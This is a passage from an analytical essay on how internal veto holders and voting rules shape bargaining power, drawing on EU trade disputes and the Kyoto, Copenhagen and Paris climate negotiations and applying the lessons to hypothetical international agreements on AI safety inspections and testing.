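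The third assumption is that all member states that want change want it in the same direction. On AI, some might want tighter rules than the present ones and others looser ones. Suppose an existing agreement allows 4 inspections and five members would ideally have 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9. Under unanimity the bloc cannot move either way. If three votes are enough, its position is 6, which helps an opponent who wants 14. But if the members want 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, a majority favours 3, and an opponent who reopened the agreement to get more inspections could end up with fewer. Meunier expects an opponent in that position not to raise the subject.

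Her model also assumes that neither side can refuse to negotiate, because trade talks cover many subjects at once and each government wants something from them. A government that dislikes AI safety rules could refuse to negotiate them, unless the other side tied them to something it wanted.

### When the demanding side can retaliate

Meunier finds that a demanding EU has no power, with one exception. If the EU can punish an opponent for refusing, the opponent can no longer keep the status quo by saying no. The voting rule then affects the result again, and majority voting gives the EU more power. Meunier drew this exception from a dispute with the United States over public contracts in the early 1990s.

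Suppose that in the inspection example, A is a bloc without the reluctant ministry, and it threatens to shut B's AI companies out of its market. To avoid this, B's ratifiers would accept up to 18 inspections instead of 14, which raises the midpoint from 10 to 12. If every member of A has to approve the exclusion, B needs to persuade only one of them to refuse, and the result goes back to 10. Under majority voting, B would have to persuade several. Some division could even make the threat more believable if a few members would welcome the exclusion because it would help their own companies.

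This exception may now be the usual case for the EU. Meunier and Nicolaïdis's *The European Union as a conflicted trade power* describes the EU as increasingly using access to its market to get its partners to change their domestic policies, including labour standards. A bloc could likewise make access depend on safety tests. The threat of losing access would probably work better on companies that sell to the bloc's consumers than on a government whose main concern is its military systems.

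It also matters how much the other side needs the market. *When speaking with a single voice isn't enough* (2014) compares two sets of trade talks in which the EU was cohesive. The EU was effective with Mexico, where bargaining power was unequal, but cohesion was not enough in the Doha Round of world trade talks, where power was more evenly matched. A bloc that demanded AI safety rules from Washington or Beijing would be closer to the EU's position in the Doha Round. In *Speaking with a Single Voice*, da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier (2014) drew on studies of subjects from trade to foreign policy and found that the EU's cohesion sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm.

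### Allies on the other side

Meunier's line runs from less change to more, but governments and voters also disagree about what kind of agreement they want. In Putnam's 45/45/10 example, a divided electorate would ratify either of two texts, while a united electorate would ratify only one. Suppose one text requires safety tests before companies release a model, the other requires inspections of data centres, and the united country wants the tests. A foreign government that could accept inspections but not tests could reach a deal with the divided country but not with the united one.

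This flexibility can leave the divided country with the text its majority likes less. If the 10 per cent who would accept either text prefer inspections, inspections would beat tests by 55 to 45 in a straight choice at home, but a foreign government that preferred tests could still get the tests text ratified. Either the EU's 65 per cent population threshold or a two-thirds rule would remove the flexibility.

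Tsebelis reaches a similar result in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. Three individuals who each have a veto may be unable to agree on any change. If each is replaced by a group that votes by majority and whose members differ, some change may become possible, because different majorities can form within each group. On this argument, a demanding bloc is more likely to find AI safety rules that a resisting country would ratify if that country's voters or parties disagree among themselves. Similar division within the demanding bloc would also make agreement easier, but the bloc would have less control over which rules it got.

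The Bonn summit of 1978 is Putnam's main example of division helping. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and those two countries complained about American oil imports, so each government was making demands on one subject and defending itself on another. At the summit, Helmut Schmidt promised additional stimulus worth 1 per cent of Germany's national product, the Japanese prime minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and Carter promised to end oil price controls by the end of 1980.

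Putnam argues that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what other governments were asking for. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry favoured a stimulus, as did the trade unions. The Finance Ministry, the central bank and the Free Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant, but his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately liked. In Japan, the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the Finance Ministry. One Finance Ministry official attributed the result 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed half and half. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

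Foreign governments could also offer things that no domestic bargain could. An American who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for more jobs in export industries. Congress could not make the German economy grow faster, but Schmidt could help do so. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, which adds a new option without changing anyone's preferences.

The Bonn promises were fairly deep, since Putnam thinks the governments would very probably not have made the same changes on the same scale, or as soon, without the summit. Breaking them would have been politically damaging, although they were not treaty obligations. They were also durable. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could easily have cheated, but he still decided to end the oil price controls. American prices were due to reach world levels in October 1981, some months later than he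 had promised. The promises were easy to verify because anyone can see a country's budget and oil prices. Limits on AI training are harder to check, so allies inside the other government would be less able to substitute for inspections.

If Bonn is a good guide, a bloc that demands AI safety rules should look for officials, legislators and researchers in the resisting country who already want those rules. It would gain most where the head of government privately agrees with them, as Schmidt did. If the government were united against the rules, the bloc would have no such allies there. Division helps here because it is on the resisting side, so it does not follow that the demanding bloc should want to be divided itself.

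### Paying the reluctant

A bloc that wants stronger rules can reduce the harm its own veto holders do by compensating them, which Mayer calls making internal side-payments. In one of his examples, from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, an official of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, visited French prune growers and arranged changes in the Community's payments to make up for what they would lose from concessions to the Americans. Meunier accepts that such payments make vetoes less likely than her model implies.

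In the inspection example, the reluctant ministry reduces the number of inspections A secures from 10 to 7. Suppose the ministry loses 1 unit for each inspection above 8, and the rest of A gains 3 units from each inspection. If A promises to compensate the ministry for every inspection above 8, the possible deals again run from 6 to 14 and the negotiators settle at 10. The rest of A gains 9 units from the three extra inspections and gives the ministry 2. The ministry may notice this gain and ask for more than 2.

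The defending side has the opposite incentive. Suppose B accepts no more than 14 inspections because its cloud companies object. If B's government compensates them so that they would accept 18, the midpoint rises from 10 to 12, and B has spent money to get a worse deal. Paying makes sense for B only if it wants an agreement and there would otherwise be none. Mayer notes that under some assumptions the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by leaving its own factions unpaid, but both are worse off if neither pays.

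Even with perfect side-payments, he adds, a divided party would not behave exactly like a unitary one, because having to bargain at home can change how people negotiate. If a bloc needed unanimity to demand AI safety rules, its hardest bargain might be with the member whose data centres would receive most of the inspectors. An opponent seeking to divide the bloc would try to win over the same member, so the bloc would have to offer it more than the opponent did.

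## What do the EU's trade negotiations show?

Member governments have let the European Commission negotiate trade agreements for all of them since the 1960s, but they have changed how much freedom it has, in one case during a negotiation. These negotiations therefore come close to a fair comparison, in which the same party bargains under different rules.

### The farm deal of 1992 and its revision

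The Uruguay Round of world trade talks, which began in 1986, nearly failed over farming. In 1987 the United States called for an end to all farm subsidies by 2000, but the EU (then the European Community) offered only to reduce them. France, Europe's largest agricultural exporter, wanted to keep its export subsidies. Britain and the Netherlands, which paid more into the farm budget than they got out, hoped the talks would force cuts. The other governments could outvote France under the treaties, but in practice they looked for consensus. A 1966 understanding called the Luxembourg Compromise also let a government claim a veto when its vital national interests were at stake. The EU could offer no more than its most reluctant member would accept, and attempts to finish the talks failed in December 1990 and a year later.

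In May 1992 the EU reformed its own farm policy, cutting the prices it guaranteed and paying farmers compensation. European officials then tried Schelling's tactic, saying that this was as far as they could go, but it didn't work. American negotiators treated the reform as the EU's own business and threatened a 200 per cent tariff on $300 million of European food. They targeted German and Italian products as well as French ones so that Germany and Italy would put pressure on France.

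Two commissioners made a deal at Blair House in Washington on 18 and 19 November. No observers from the member states attended. According to Meunier's *Divided but United*, the only specific text that governments had for the next week was a two-page American press release. She thinks the deal was possible because the reform had loosened the Commission's mandate and the habit of consensus had weakened, which let the commissioners make an offer that France opposed. The United States and most member states gained from the deal.

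France spent 1993 trying to undo the Blair House deal. A new government, elected in March after a campaign that attacked the deal, threatened a veto. At first only Ireland supported reopening the agreement. Then in August the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, surprised his own ministers by siding partly with France. On 20 September, 35 ministers agreed to seek a "clarification" from the Americans, to monitor the Commission constantly and, informally, to approve the results of the Uruguay Round only by consensus, which gave France its veto back. With its authority to put a finished deal to Congress without amendments due to expire on 15 December, the American government chose to renegotiate rather than risk a collapse.

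| Term | Blair House, November 1992 | Final terms, December 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the volume of subsidised exports | 21 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Cut in spending on export subsidies | 36 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Cut in internal price support | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Level from which the export cuts start | 1986–90 average | 1991–92 |
| "Peace clause" shielding permitted subsidies from trade actions | 6 years | 9 years |
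| Access for imports | Fixed product by product | Fixed by type of product, such as meat |
| EU compensation payments to farmers | Exempt from cuts | Exempt from cuts |

The percentages stayed the same, so the EU gained mostly from the change in starting point. Subsidised exports had grown since the late 1980s, and the later start let the EU begin from a higher level and end at the same one. Suppose exports averaged 100 units in 1986–90 and 120 in 1991–92, and equal yearly cuts bring them down to 79 after six years. The EU could then subsidise about 527 units in total starting from 100, and about 577 starting from 120. Meunier puts the actual gain at 8 million tons of grain. She also writes that the timetable for the cuts grew from six years to nine, but the treaty text in SUNS's *Agreement on Agriculture* gives six years for the cuts and nine only for the article containing the peace clause.

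It is unclear how much the concessions to France were worth. *Who Speaks for Europe?* (Meunier and Nicolaïdis, 1999) calls them symbolic, but *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) reports that a member of the American delegation thought them very significant. Meunier co-wrote both works.

Neither version required deep reform. The economists Josling, Honma and colleagues (1994) judged in *The Uruguay Round Agreement on Agriculture* that the final agreement liberalised markets only modestly and would have little immediate effect on most countries' policies, because many governments had already begun their reforms. Its main use was to lock those reforms in. The Blair House text already contained the exemption for the EU's compensation payments, so the Commission had also protected European farmers when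 it had more freedom to negotiate.

Other factors complicate the comparison. New governments had taken office in both Paris and Washington, and the American deadline was close. Kohl may have been repaying France for something in that summer's currency crisis. France also got concessions from its own partners, including more money for land taken out of production and, on the last day, the stronger EU powers against unfairly cheap imports that Germany had long opposed. Still, the EU's market was the same size in both years, and most member states had wanted to leave Blair House alone, which a majority vote would have allowed them to do. The return of the veto is the most likely reason the terms moved towards France.

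### Public contracts and open skies

Majority voting served the EU better when the EU was making the demands. In 1990 it opened public contracts in water, energy, transport and telecommunications to bidders from all its members. The same law gave European bids a 3 per cent price advantage and let buyers reject bids in which less than half the value was European. The Commission wanted this clause so that it could offer to drop it if the United States relaxed the Buy American Act, which gave domestic products an advantage of 6 to 12 per cent in federal purchases.

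The Americans threatened sanctions, and the two sides reached a partial deal in April 1993. Two months later, American officials revealed that Germany, which had opposed the clause from the start, had quietly agreed to ignore it in telecommunications. Germany could have had the clause removed if the EU had required unanimity, but not under qualified majority voting. The Commission declared the German deal illegal and carried on. In April 1994 the United States accepted several of the EU's original demands, but the EU withdrew its concessions on telecommunications, which had been the Americans' main objective. This dispute is the basis for Meunier's exception for a demanding bloc that can retaliate.

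The EU had no common position on air travel. The United States wanted "open skies" agreements, which remove limits on routes, fares and the number of flights. Britain, France and Germany resisted in order to protect their national airlines. But most member states had refused to let the Commission negotiate, so the Americans could approach the smaller countries one at a time. The Netherlands signed first, in September 1992. In 1995 the Commission asked six other small states not to follow and threatened to take them to court. Governments gave the Commission a mandate in June 1996, but only for secondary matters such as access to reservation systems. It would have needed a new mandate to discuss traffic rights, the central issue.

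Meunier concludes that the Americans did better than they would have against a bloc voting by unanimity, because the three large states would have set its position. Whether Europeans did worse depends on their interests. The Dutch airline KLM and the Belgian airline Sabena, for example, had small home markets and wanted liberalisation. The American method of negotiating with countries individually produced deep commitments from willing countries and none from the others. A government that wanted AI inspections could try the same with individual EU members, if no common rule prevented them from signing.

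### One region and 27 parliaments

A veto can also come after the negotiators have finished. Hurrelmann (2023) explains that the EU's trade agreement with Canada, CETA, is a mixed agreement because it covers some investment matters that the EU controls jointly with its members. Belgium could not sign it without the consent of its regions, and in October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused, so the EU and Canada had to postpone the signing by three days.

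Wallonia won assurances but no changes to the treaty text. The EU and Canada expanded a joint statement on how to interpret the agreement. The statement confirmed governments' right to regulate. Belgium also promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement's investor tribunals were lawful, and in 2019 the Court found that they were. Opponents elsewhere in Europe had achieved more some months before Wallonia won its assurances, when Canada agreed to replace private arbitrators with a standing investment court, even though the talks had formally ended in 2014.

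Most of CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU, has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017. Canada needed one act of parliament to reach that stage, passed in May 2017, and its government can complete ratification by an order once all the EU members have ratified, according to HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025). The European side has moved more slowly, according to the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)*).

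| Year | EU members that ratified |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Latvia, Denmark, Malta, Croatia, Estonia, Czech Republic, Spain |
| 2018 | Portugal, Lithuania, Sweden |
| 2019 | Finland, Austria, Slovakia |
| 2020 | Luxembourg, Romania |
| 2022 | Netherlands |
| 2023 | Germany |
| Not ratified | Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia |

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 482 to 108 to call for faster ratification of the EU's trade agreement with Canada (MLex, *EU's Canada trade agreement needs swift ratification, lawmakers urge*, 2026). By September ratification was back on the agenda in Ireland (Keane, *A pillar on shaky foundations*, 2026). Yet in November Canada's envoy to the EU said that Brussels had removed a passage about ratification from the joint statement of a summit in Montreal (CP24, *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade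 deal in EU summit text*, 2026).

The ten governments are under little pressure to ratify, because the trade part works without them. Trade between the EU and Canada rose by 71 per cent between 2016 and 2023, according to a Commission study reported in *With CETA, the EU and Canada have increased bilateral trade* (De La Feld, 2025), though it was already growing before the agreement. The parts still suspended are mainly investor protection and the court where investors could enforce it. An AI agreement could be split in a similar way. If safety tests for commercial products fell under the EU's own powers and inspections of sensitive laboratories under national ones, the tests might start at once while the inspections waited for 27 ratifications.

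### Making a divided party's promises believable

When France reopened the Blair House agreement, other governments doubted that the EU could keep its commitments. Australia's trade minister questioned its credibility if it "cannot deliver on the outcome of a negotiation". In 1974, Congress had addressed the same doubt about the United States by guaranteeing trade agreements a yes-or-no vote without amendments.

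An invented example shows why a ban on amendments matters. A legislature has three equal groups. The partner's concessions in a trade agreement give each group 3 units of benefit. In return, the agreement makes three concessions to the partner. Each one takes 1 unit from two of the groups, a different pair each time. Every group loses 2 units in total, so it still gains 1 overall and would approve the agreement. But if amendments are allowed, the two groups that lose from a concession can remove it by two votes to one. After three such votes, the partner gets nothing and walks away. Legislators who foresee this might hold back, though each could still please voters at home by voting for the amendments.

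With an up-or-down vote, American negotiators can still cite the risk of rejection, but their trading partner no longer has to fear that Congress will keep the benefits and remove the American concessions. But Congress grants this procedure only for a limited time, and in 1993 the Americans had to choose between making concessions to France and missing the deadline. The authority lapsed in 1994, and Congress did not renew it until 2002.

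The EU gets a similar effect by keeping an agreement within its own powers, which avoids 27 national ratifications. Meunier and Nicolaïdis warn that the gain is smaller in practice, because large states have kept an informal veto over EU-only agreements too. The scope of the EU's own powers has also changed. The Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the EU and its members shared powers over much of the trade in services. Meunier and Nicolaïdis recount in *The European Union as a Trade Power* that governments at Nice in 2000 made most services an EU matter but kept exceptions for culture, education and health.

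The Commission has since begun splitting its agreements. It negotiated two parallel texts with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. One is a broad partnership between Mercosur and both the EU and its member states. The other is an interim agreement between Mercosur and the EU alone, which contains essentially the same trade obligations and lapses when the broad one enters into force. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026), the Council authorised the interim agreement on 9 January 2026, and it has applied provisionally since 1 May.

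Five governments (France, Poland, Austria, Ireland and Hungary) voted against the EU's agreement with Mercosur in January, and Belgium abstained, which counts the same as a vote against. The six have about 31 per cent of the EU's population, and blocking takes more than 35 per cent. Italy, with about 13 per cent, could have blocked the agreement by joining them. It had withheld its support in December, but gave it after the Commission offered farmers earlier access to EU money. Under the rules that apply to the EU's agreement with Canada, any one of the six could have stopped the Mercosur agreement alone.

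The opponents instead went to court, where Poland asked the judges to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. On 29 September the Court's vice-president refused the suspension because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, but the main case continues. The European Parliament has separately asked the Court whether the agreements are compatible with the EU treaties, and Jornal de Brasília's *Acordo Mercosul-UE só deve ter chancela de tribunal europeu no fim* (2026) reported that an answer was unlikely before the end of 2027. Splitting the agreement got its trade rules working in under four months, but the Court could still undo the commitment.

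### Veto holders and trade agreements in the statistics

These EU cases each have their own peculiarities. *Vetoing Co-operation* (2007), by Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse, looks for a general pattern among pairs of countries over the second half of the twentieth century. Its index of veto holders reflects both how many branches of government can block a change and how far those branches differ politically. The higher a pair scored, the less likely it was to sign a preferential trade agreement, which lowers barriers only among its members. *Veto Players and the Design of Preferential Trade Agreements* (2017), by Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig, examines what such agreements contain and finds that governments with many veto holders tend to sign less ambitious ones.

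This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that every commitment from a divided government is weak. Such a government may avoid deep promises that it expects its legislature to reject, while a less constrained one may sign them and later break some. Comparing texts at signing can't show which promises will be broken.

Section 301 is an American law that lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. Clark and colleagues use Duchesne's data on 75 cases brought under it between 1975 and 1993, 20 of which targeted the EU. Duchesne found that the United States succeeded less often when the target's government faced more constraints at home. It did much better against Japan, where a majority government faces no institutional veto, than against the EU.

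But the EU was also the only major target that could hurt the United States as much as the United States could hurt it. Duchesne compared each side's exports to the other as a share of its own economy. A ratio of 1 means a break in trade would hurt both sides equally. The ratio was 1.03 for the EU, 0.25 for Japan and 0.08 for Canada. With so few large targets, it is hard to separate the effect of many veto holders from that of a large market. Clark and colleagues add that easy cases probably ended before they became formal ones, so the 75 are not typical disputes. The United States made the demands in all of them, so they offer no evidence that constraints help a party that wants others to change.

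### Does the size of the market explain the results?

The EU's size can't fully explain its success in trade negotiations. Meunier and Nicolaidis do see its market as an essential source of power, since foreigners want access and fear exclusion. But Clark and colleagues point out that the six-member Community did better against a much stronger United States in the 1960s than the twelve-member Community did in the Uruguay Round. The Blair House agreement is even better evidence, because its terms changed within thirteen months while the market stayed the same.

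The tariffs of 2025 test the opposite claim, that a unitary state is the tougher bargainer. On 2 April, President Trump announced new tariffs of 20 per cent on the EU and 34 per cent on China, which already faced others. Within two days China answered with a matching tariff and export licensing for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Within ten days the new American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and China's had reached 125. In May the two governments cut these to 30 and 10 per cent. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After the two presidents met on 30 October, China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States lowered its new tariffs to 20 per cent.

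The EU prepared to retaliate but never did. Every member state except Hungary approved tariffs on about €21 billion of American goods in April, and the EU suspended them when the United States paused its own higher rates. In July governments approved a larger list covering €93 billion. Three days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, settled with Trump in Scotland for a 15 per cent American tariff on most EU goods (Demokraatti's *EU:n ja Yhdysvaltain kauppasopimus hyväksyttiin EU-parlamentissa* (2026)). The EU agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

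The EU secured a lower tariff for its exporters than China did, and Chinese goods also still faced older American tariffs. But China gave up less than the EU, keeping a 10 per cent tariff on American goods and its April licensing system, and it made the United States retreat twice.

Disunity explains little of this. The EU did not need unanimity to retaliate, and its governments had twice voted for retaliation almost unanimously, although they disagreed about how much risk to take. Other differences between the EU and China look more important. The United States bought about a fifth of the EU's goods exports in 2024 and about a seventh of China's. European governments also relied on American forces and American help for Ukraine, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the deal partly on those grounds. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, so it could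 stop American factories within weeks.

Japan and South Korea are unitary states that depend on the United States for their defence and have no leverage over it comparable to China's control of rare earths. Both accepted a 15 per cent tariff that same July and promised large investments in the United States. If unity had been decisive, they should have got clearly better terms than the EU.

Division did matter after the deal. Approval in the EU took months, during which Trump demanded Greenland and the legal basis of his tariffs came into doubt. According to Xinhua's *EU Parliament approves EU-U.S. trade deal legislation* (2026), the law that the European Parliament passed in June 2026 lets the EU suspend the agreement if Washington breaks its promises, and ends the agreement in 2029 unless the EU renews it. One ground for suspension is that American tariffs stay above 15 per cent (The Express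 Tribune's *European Parliament approves long-delayed EU-US trade agreement* (2026)). The EU thus gained a way out of the agreement but made its own commitment less durable. The delay also carried a risk, because Trump had threatened much higher tariffs if the EU did not act by 4 July.

In a negotiation over AI, Europe's nearest equivalent to rare earths is the Dutch company ASML's machines, which are essential for making the most advanced chips. The Dutch government issues the export licences for them, so the EU could use them as leverage only if the Netherlands agreed.

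## What do the climate negotiations show?

In trade talks, the EU and its partners could reward each other with access to their markets. A government that cuts greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, pays for the cuts itself and shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country does best if the others make the cuts. The United States and the EU have both made three rounds of promises to cut emissions since 1997. American presidents faced a Senate that opposed new commitments, and the EU's governments had to agree on a common position before they could propose it to other countries.

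### Kyoto and the Senate

In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate new commitments for rich countries and none for developing ones. Officials who took part recalled in interviews for *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie 2013) that the Treasury and the other American economic agencies had paid little attention. That changed after July 1996, when the United States first said it would accept legally binding targets. The Treasury's two most senior officials then argued against action until President Clinton overruled them in October 1997.

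By then the Senate had set its own terms. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a 95–0 vote, with five senators absent, for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed signing any agreement that set new limits for rich countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. It had no legal force, but 34 of those senators could have blocked a treaty. The White House had let its own party vote for the resolution to avoid a fight, and many of the officials Downie interviewed called that decision a big mistake.

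No text could satisfy both the Senate and the Berlin terms. In the Panama Canal talks, Carter's warnings about 67 senators gave him some leverage because Panama could offer what the senators wanted. In the climate talks, the senators wanted commitments from China and India, which the Berlin terms exempted. The American negotiators did not keep to the Senate's limit either. Clinton had proposed that the United States return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2008–2012, while the EU wanted rich countries to cut theirs by 15 per cent by 2010. At Kyoto in December, after Vice-President Al Gore intervened, the United States accepted a 7 per cent cut and the EU accepted 8 per cent. These figures are not quite comparable with the opening positions because the negotiators also raised the number of gases covered from three to six.

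In return, the United States won the flexible mechanisms, mainly emissions trading, under which a country that cuts more than it has to can sell the surplus to one that cuts less. The United States wanted trading partly because Congress had rejected Clinton's energy tax in 1993, which left trading as the only market-based way to reduce emissions. The Energy Department linked targets to flexibility, and one official told Downie that "the tougher the targets the greater flexibility should be". Trading made the American promise cheaper, but it weakened the agreement as a whole because Russia and Ukraine, where industry had collapsed since 1990, had allowances to sell without making any new cuts.

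The senators did not get the commitments they had demanded, although six of them had been at Kyoto with the American delegation (Byrd 1998, *Global Climate Change*). An American diplomatic campaign in 1998 produced only voluntary targets from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, and Congress barred spending on it. In 2001 President Bush rejected it for the two reasons given in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (Milkoreit 2019) calls this involuntary defection, but the term fits only loosely because Clinton knew the Senate's terms before his negotiators agreed to the text.

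The American exit nearly ended the Protocol. It could take effect only once the rich countries that had ratified it accounted for 55 per cent of rich countries' 1990 emissions, and the United States accounted for about 36 per cent. Russia could then demand concessions in return for ratifying. The Protocol took effect in 2005.

### A target shared among fifteen governments

In the inspection example, one number applied to every member of the bloc, so the most reluctant member set the limit for all of them. The EU avoided this at Kyoto by promising a combined cut of 8 per cent. It then divided that cut into legally binding national targets according to how rich each member was, as the European Commission explains. *Implementing the Kyoto Protocol in the European Community* (2004) lists the targets, some of which are in this table.

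| Member state | Change allowed in emissions from 1990 to 2008–2012 |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −28 per cent |
| Germany, Denmark | −21 per cent |
| United Kingdom | −12.5 per cent |
| France, Finland | No change |
| Spain | +15 per cent |
| Greece | +25 per cent |
| Portugal | +27 per cent |
| All fifteen together | −8 per cent |

In a hypothetical bloc of two states, the first emits 75 units and will cut by 20 per cent, to 60. The second is poorer, emits 25 and insists on room to grow by 28 per cent, to 32. Together they go from 100 units to 92, a cut of 8 per cent. If both had to accept the same percentage and each had a veto, the poorer state would block any cut.

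EU members struggled to agree on their shares of the emissions cut. In 1997 the Dutch government, which then chaired the EU's meetings, asked researchers to work out what each country could reasonably contribute, given differences such as economic structure. After Kyoto lowered the total cut, the countries with the toughest targets wanted to start again. The newspaper European Voice reported that environment ministers settled the dispute in June 1998 at a bad-tempered all-night meeting. Austria's cut went from 25 per cent to 13, and some poorer members accepted less growth in emissions. In 2002 Denmark was still unhappy with its share, and CORDIS's *Environment Council ratifies Kyoto Protocol* reported that the EU could ratify because the Danes agreed to postpone the argument until 2006.

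The EU and its members then deposited their ratifications together on 31 May 2002, according to the UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention. A member that missed its national target would not put the EU in breach of Kyoto as long as the EU met its overall target, according to a Commission report on EU Monitor, but that member would still be in breach of EU law. The EU met its target, though it is less certain how demanding the target was, because a good part of Germany's cut came from the closure of East German factories after reunification, and Britain's owed much to a switch from coal to gas that had other causes. Even so, the bloc as a whole agreed to cut emissions by 8 per cent, which Portugal and Greece would never have accepted as a national target.

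### The Hague and Copenhagen

Governments met in The Hague in November 2000 to write the detailed rules for the Kyoto Protocol. The United States wanted to trade emissions without limits and to count the carbon that its forests and farmland absorb. The EU wanted countries to make most of their emissions cuts at home. Its fifteen governments had to meet before they could change position, while other delegations waited. On the last night the British deputy prime minister, John Prescott, worked out a compromise with the Americans. When he took it to the other EU ministers, several refused it, and there was no time left to negotiate another.

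The EU's procedure may not be to blame for the collapse. Downie's interviewees recalled that by 2000 Gore's advisers thought climate policy would lose him votes in industrial states, and the Senate was no more willing to ratify than before. A deal in The Hague might have had no more effect in Washington than the Protocol itself. But the refusal did hurt the EU, which in Bonn in 2001, with the Americans gone, accepted generous allowances for forests to keep Japan, Canada and Russia in.

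The next attempt at a full agreement came in Copenhagen in 2009. By then China had become the largest emitter, and *Multipolarity and the new world (dis)order* (Roberts 2011) finds a very different balance of power in the talks. The EU wanted binding targets and offered to raise its cut from 20 per cent to 30 if others did something comparable. President Obama wanted an agreement that he would not have to send to the Senate, so he proposed that every country write its own non-binding pledge. He settled the outline in a late-night meeting with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, with no European leader present. The EU had agreed its position weeks earlier, so slow coordination explains less here than it does in The Hague. The two largest emitters both preferred voluntary pledges, and the EU had no way to punish them for it. Meunier expects a demanding EU to get nothing in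 this position.

The Americans did make one demand of China, for some way of checking that it made the cuts it announced, partly because no senator would accept a promise that only the United States had to keep. China objected that outside checks on measures it paid for itself would violate its sovereignty. The Copenhagen Accord therefore provided for "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. In Cancún a year later, governments set up a procedure for this, under which developing countries report every two years, experts analyse the reports and other governments can ask questions. Rich countries got a slightly stricter version. Neither procedure involved inspectors or penalties, but China had not accepted even this much before.

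C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* notes that the conference never formally adopted the Copenhagen Accord. Many governments thought it unfair and did not believe it would work. Milkoreit adds that they doubted American promises in particular because of what had happened after Kyoto. The United States pledged to cut its emissions by about 17 per cent from their 2005 level by 2020. That was only about 4 per cent below the 1990 level, a smaller cut than it had promised in 1997.

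### Writing the Paris Agreement around the Senate

Obama pursued the same design for another six years. An American president can join an agreement without a new Senate vote if its obligations are procedural and repeat what the Senate has already approved, or if existing American law covers them. The Senate had approved the UN climate convention in 1992, so an agreement under it could require countries to report, but a binding duty to cut emissions would have needed 67 Senate votes. The blog Duck of Minerva (2014) reported that the American envoy Todd Stern said openly in 2014 that only parts of the deal should be legally binding.

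To make this acceptable abroad, Obama needed China's cooperation. The two governments announced their national targets together in November 2014, and Milkoreit argues that other governments could hardly expect a different kind of agreement after that. Obama also tightened rules on cars and power plants, so that his pledge no longer depended on Congress.

The Senate's role in approving treaties affected even single words of the Paris Agreement. On the last afternoon of the talks, 12 December 2015, the final draft read that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, where earlier drafts had "should". American lawyers concluded that "shall" would create a new legal duty and send the agreement to the Senate. After hurried talks, a UN official announced the change back to "should" in the closing session as one of several technical corrections, and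 nobody reopened the text.

As a result, the Paris Agreement obliges each country to submit a target, renew it every five years, report on its progress and take part in a review, but not to reach the target. The EU gave up its demand for binding targets and left the Paris talks without the detailed reporting rules it had wanted. Milkoreit concludes that the Americans used a stubborn Congress to convince everyone else that voluntary pledges were the only possible deal. This fits Schelling's conjecture well, since the constraint gave the United States the terms it asked for. But those terms weakened everyone's commitments, including China's.

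They also did little to keep the United States in. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left on 4 November 2020 and returned on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). That same month, President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026), which reprints an environmental institute's protest. The United States will leave the convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026).

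This last withdrawal shows a limit of the argument that veto holders protect an agreement once it exists. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, shows that if several people must all consent before a country breaks a promise, the country will keep the promise as long as any one of them wants to keep it. But Harstad assumes that a breach needs the same consent as the promise did. The Senate had consented to the climate convention, and the president withdrew without asking the Senate. A later president who wants to rejoin the Paris Agreement will first have to rejoin the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether that needs another Senate vote. Divided power in the United States thus made it hard to join a strong agreement, but it didn't keep the president from easily leaving a weak one.

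The table compares the two parties' promises. The United States' percentages for Copenhagen and Paris are relative to 2005, when its emissions were higher than in 1990.

| Agreement and party | Depth of its promise | Bindingness | Verification | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, United States | 7 per cent below 1990 by 2008–2012 | Binding if ratified | Yearly reports and expert review | Never ratified |
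| Kyoto, EU | 8 per cent below 1990 by 2008–2012 | Binding | Yearly reports and expert review | Ratified and met |
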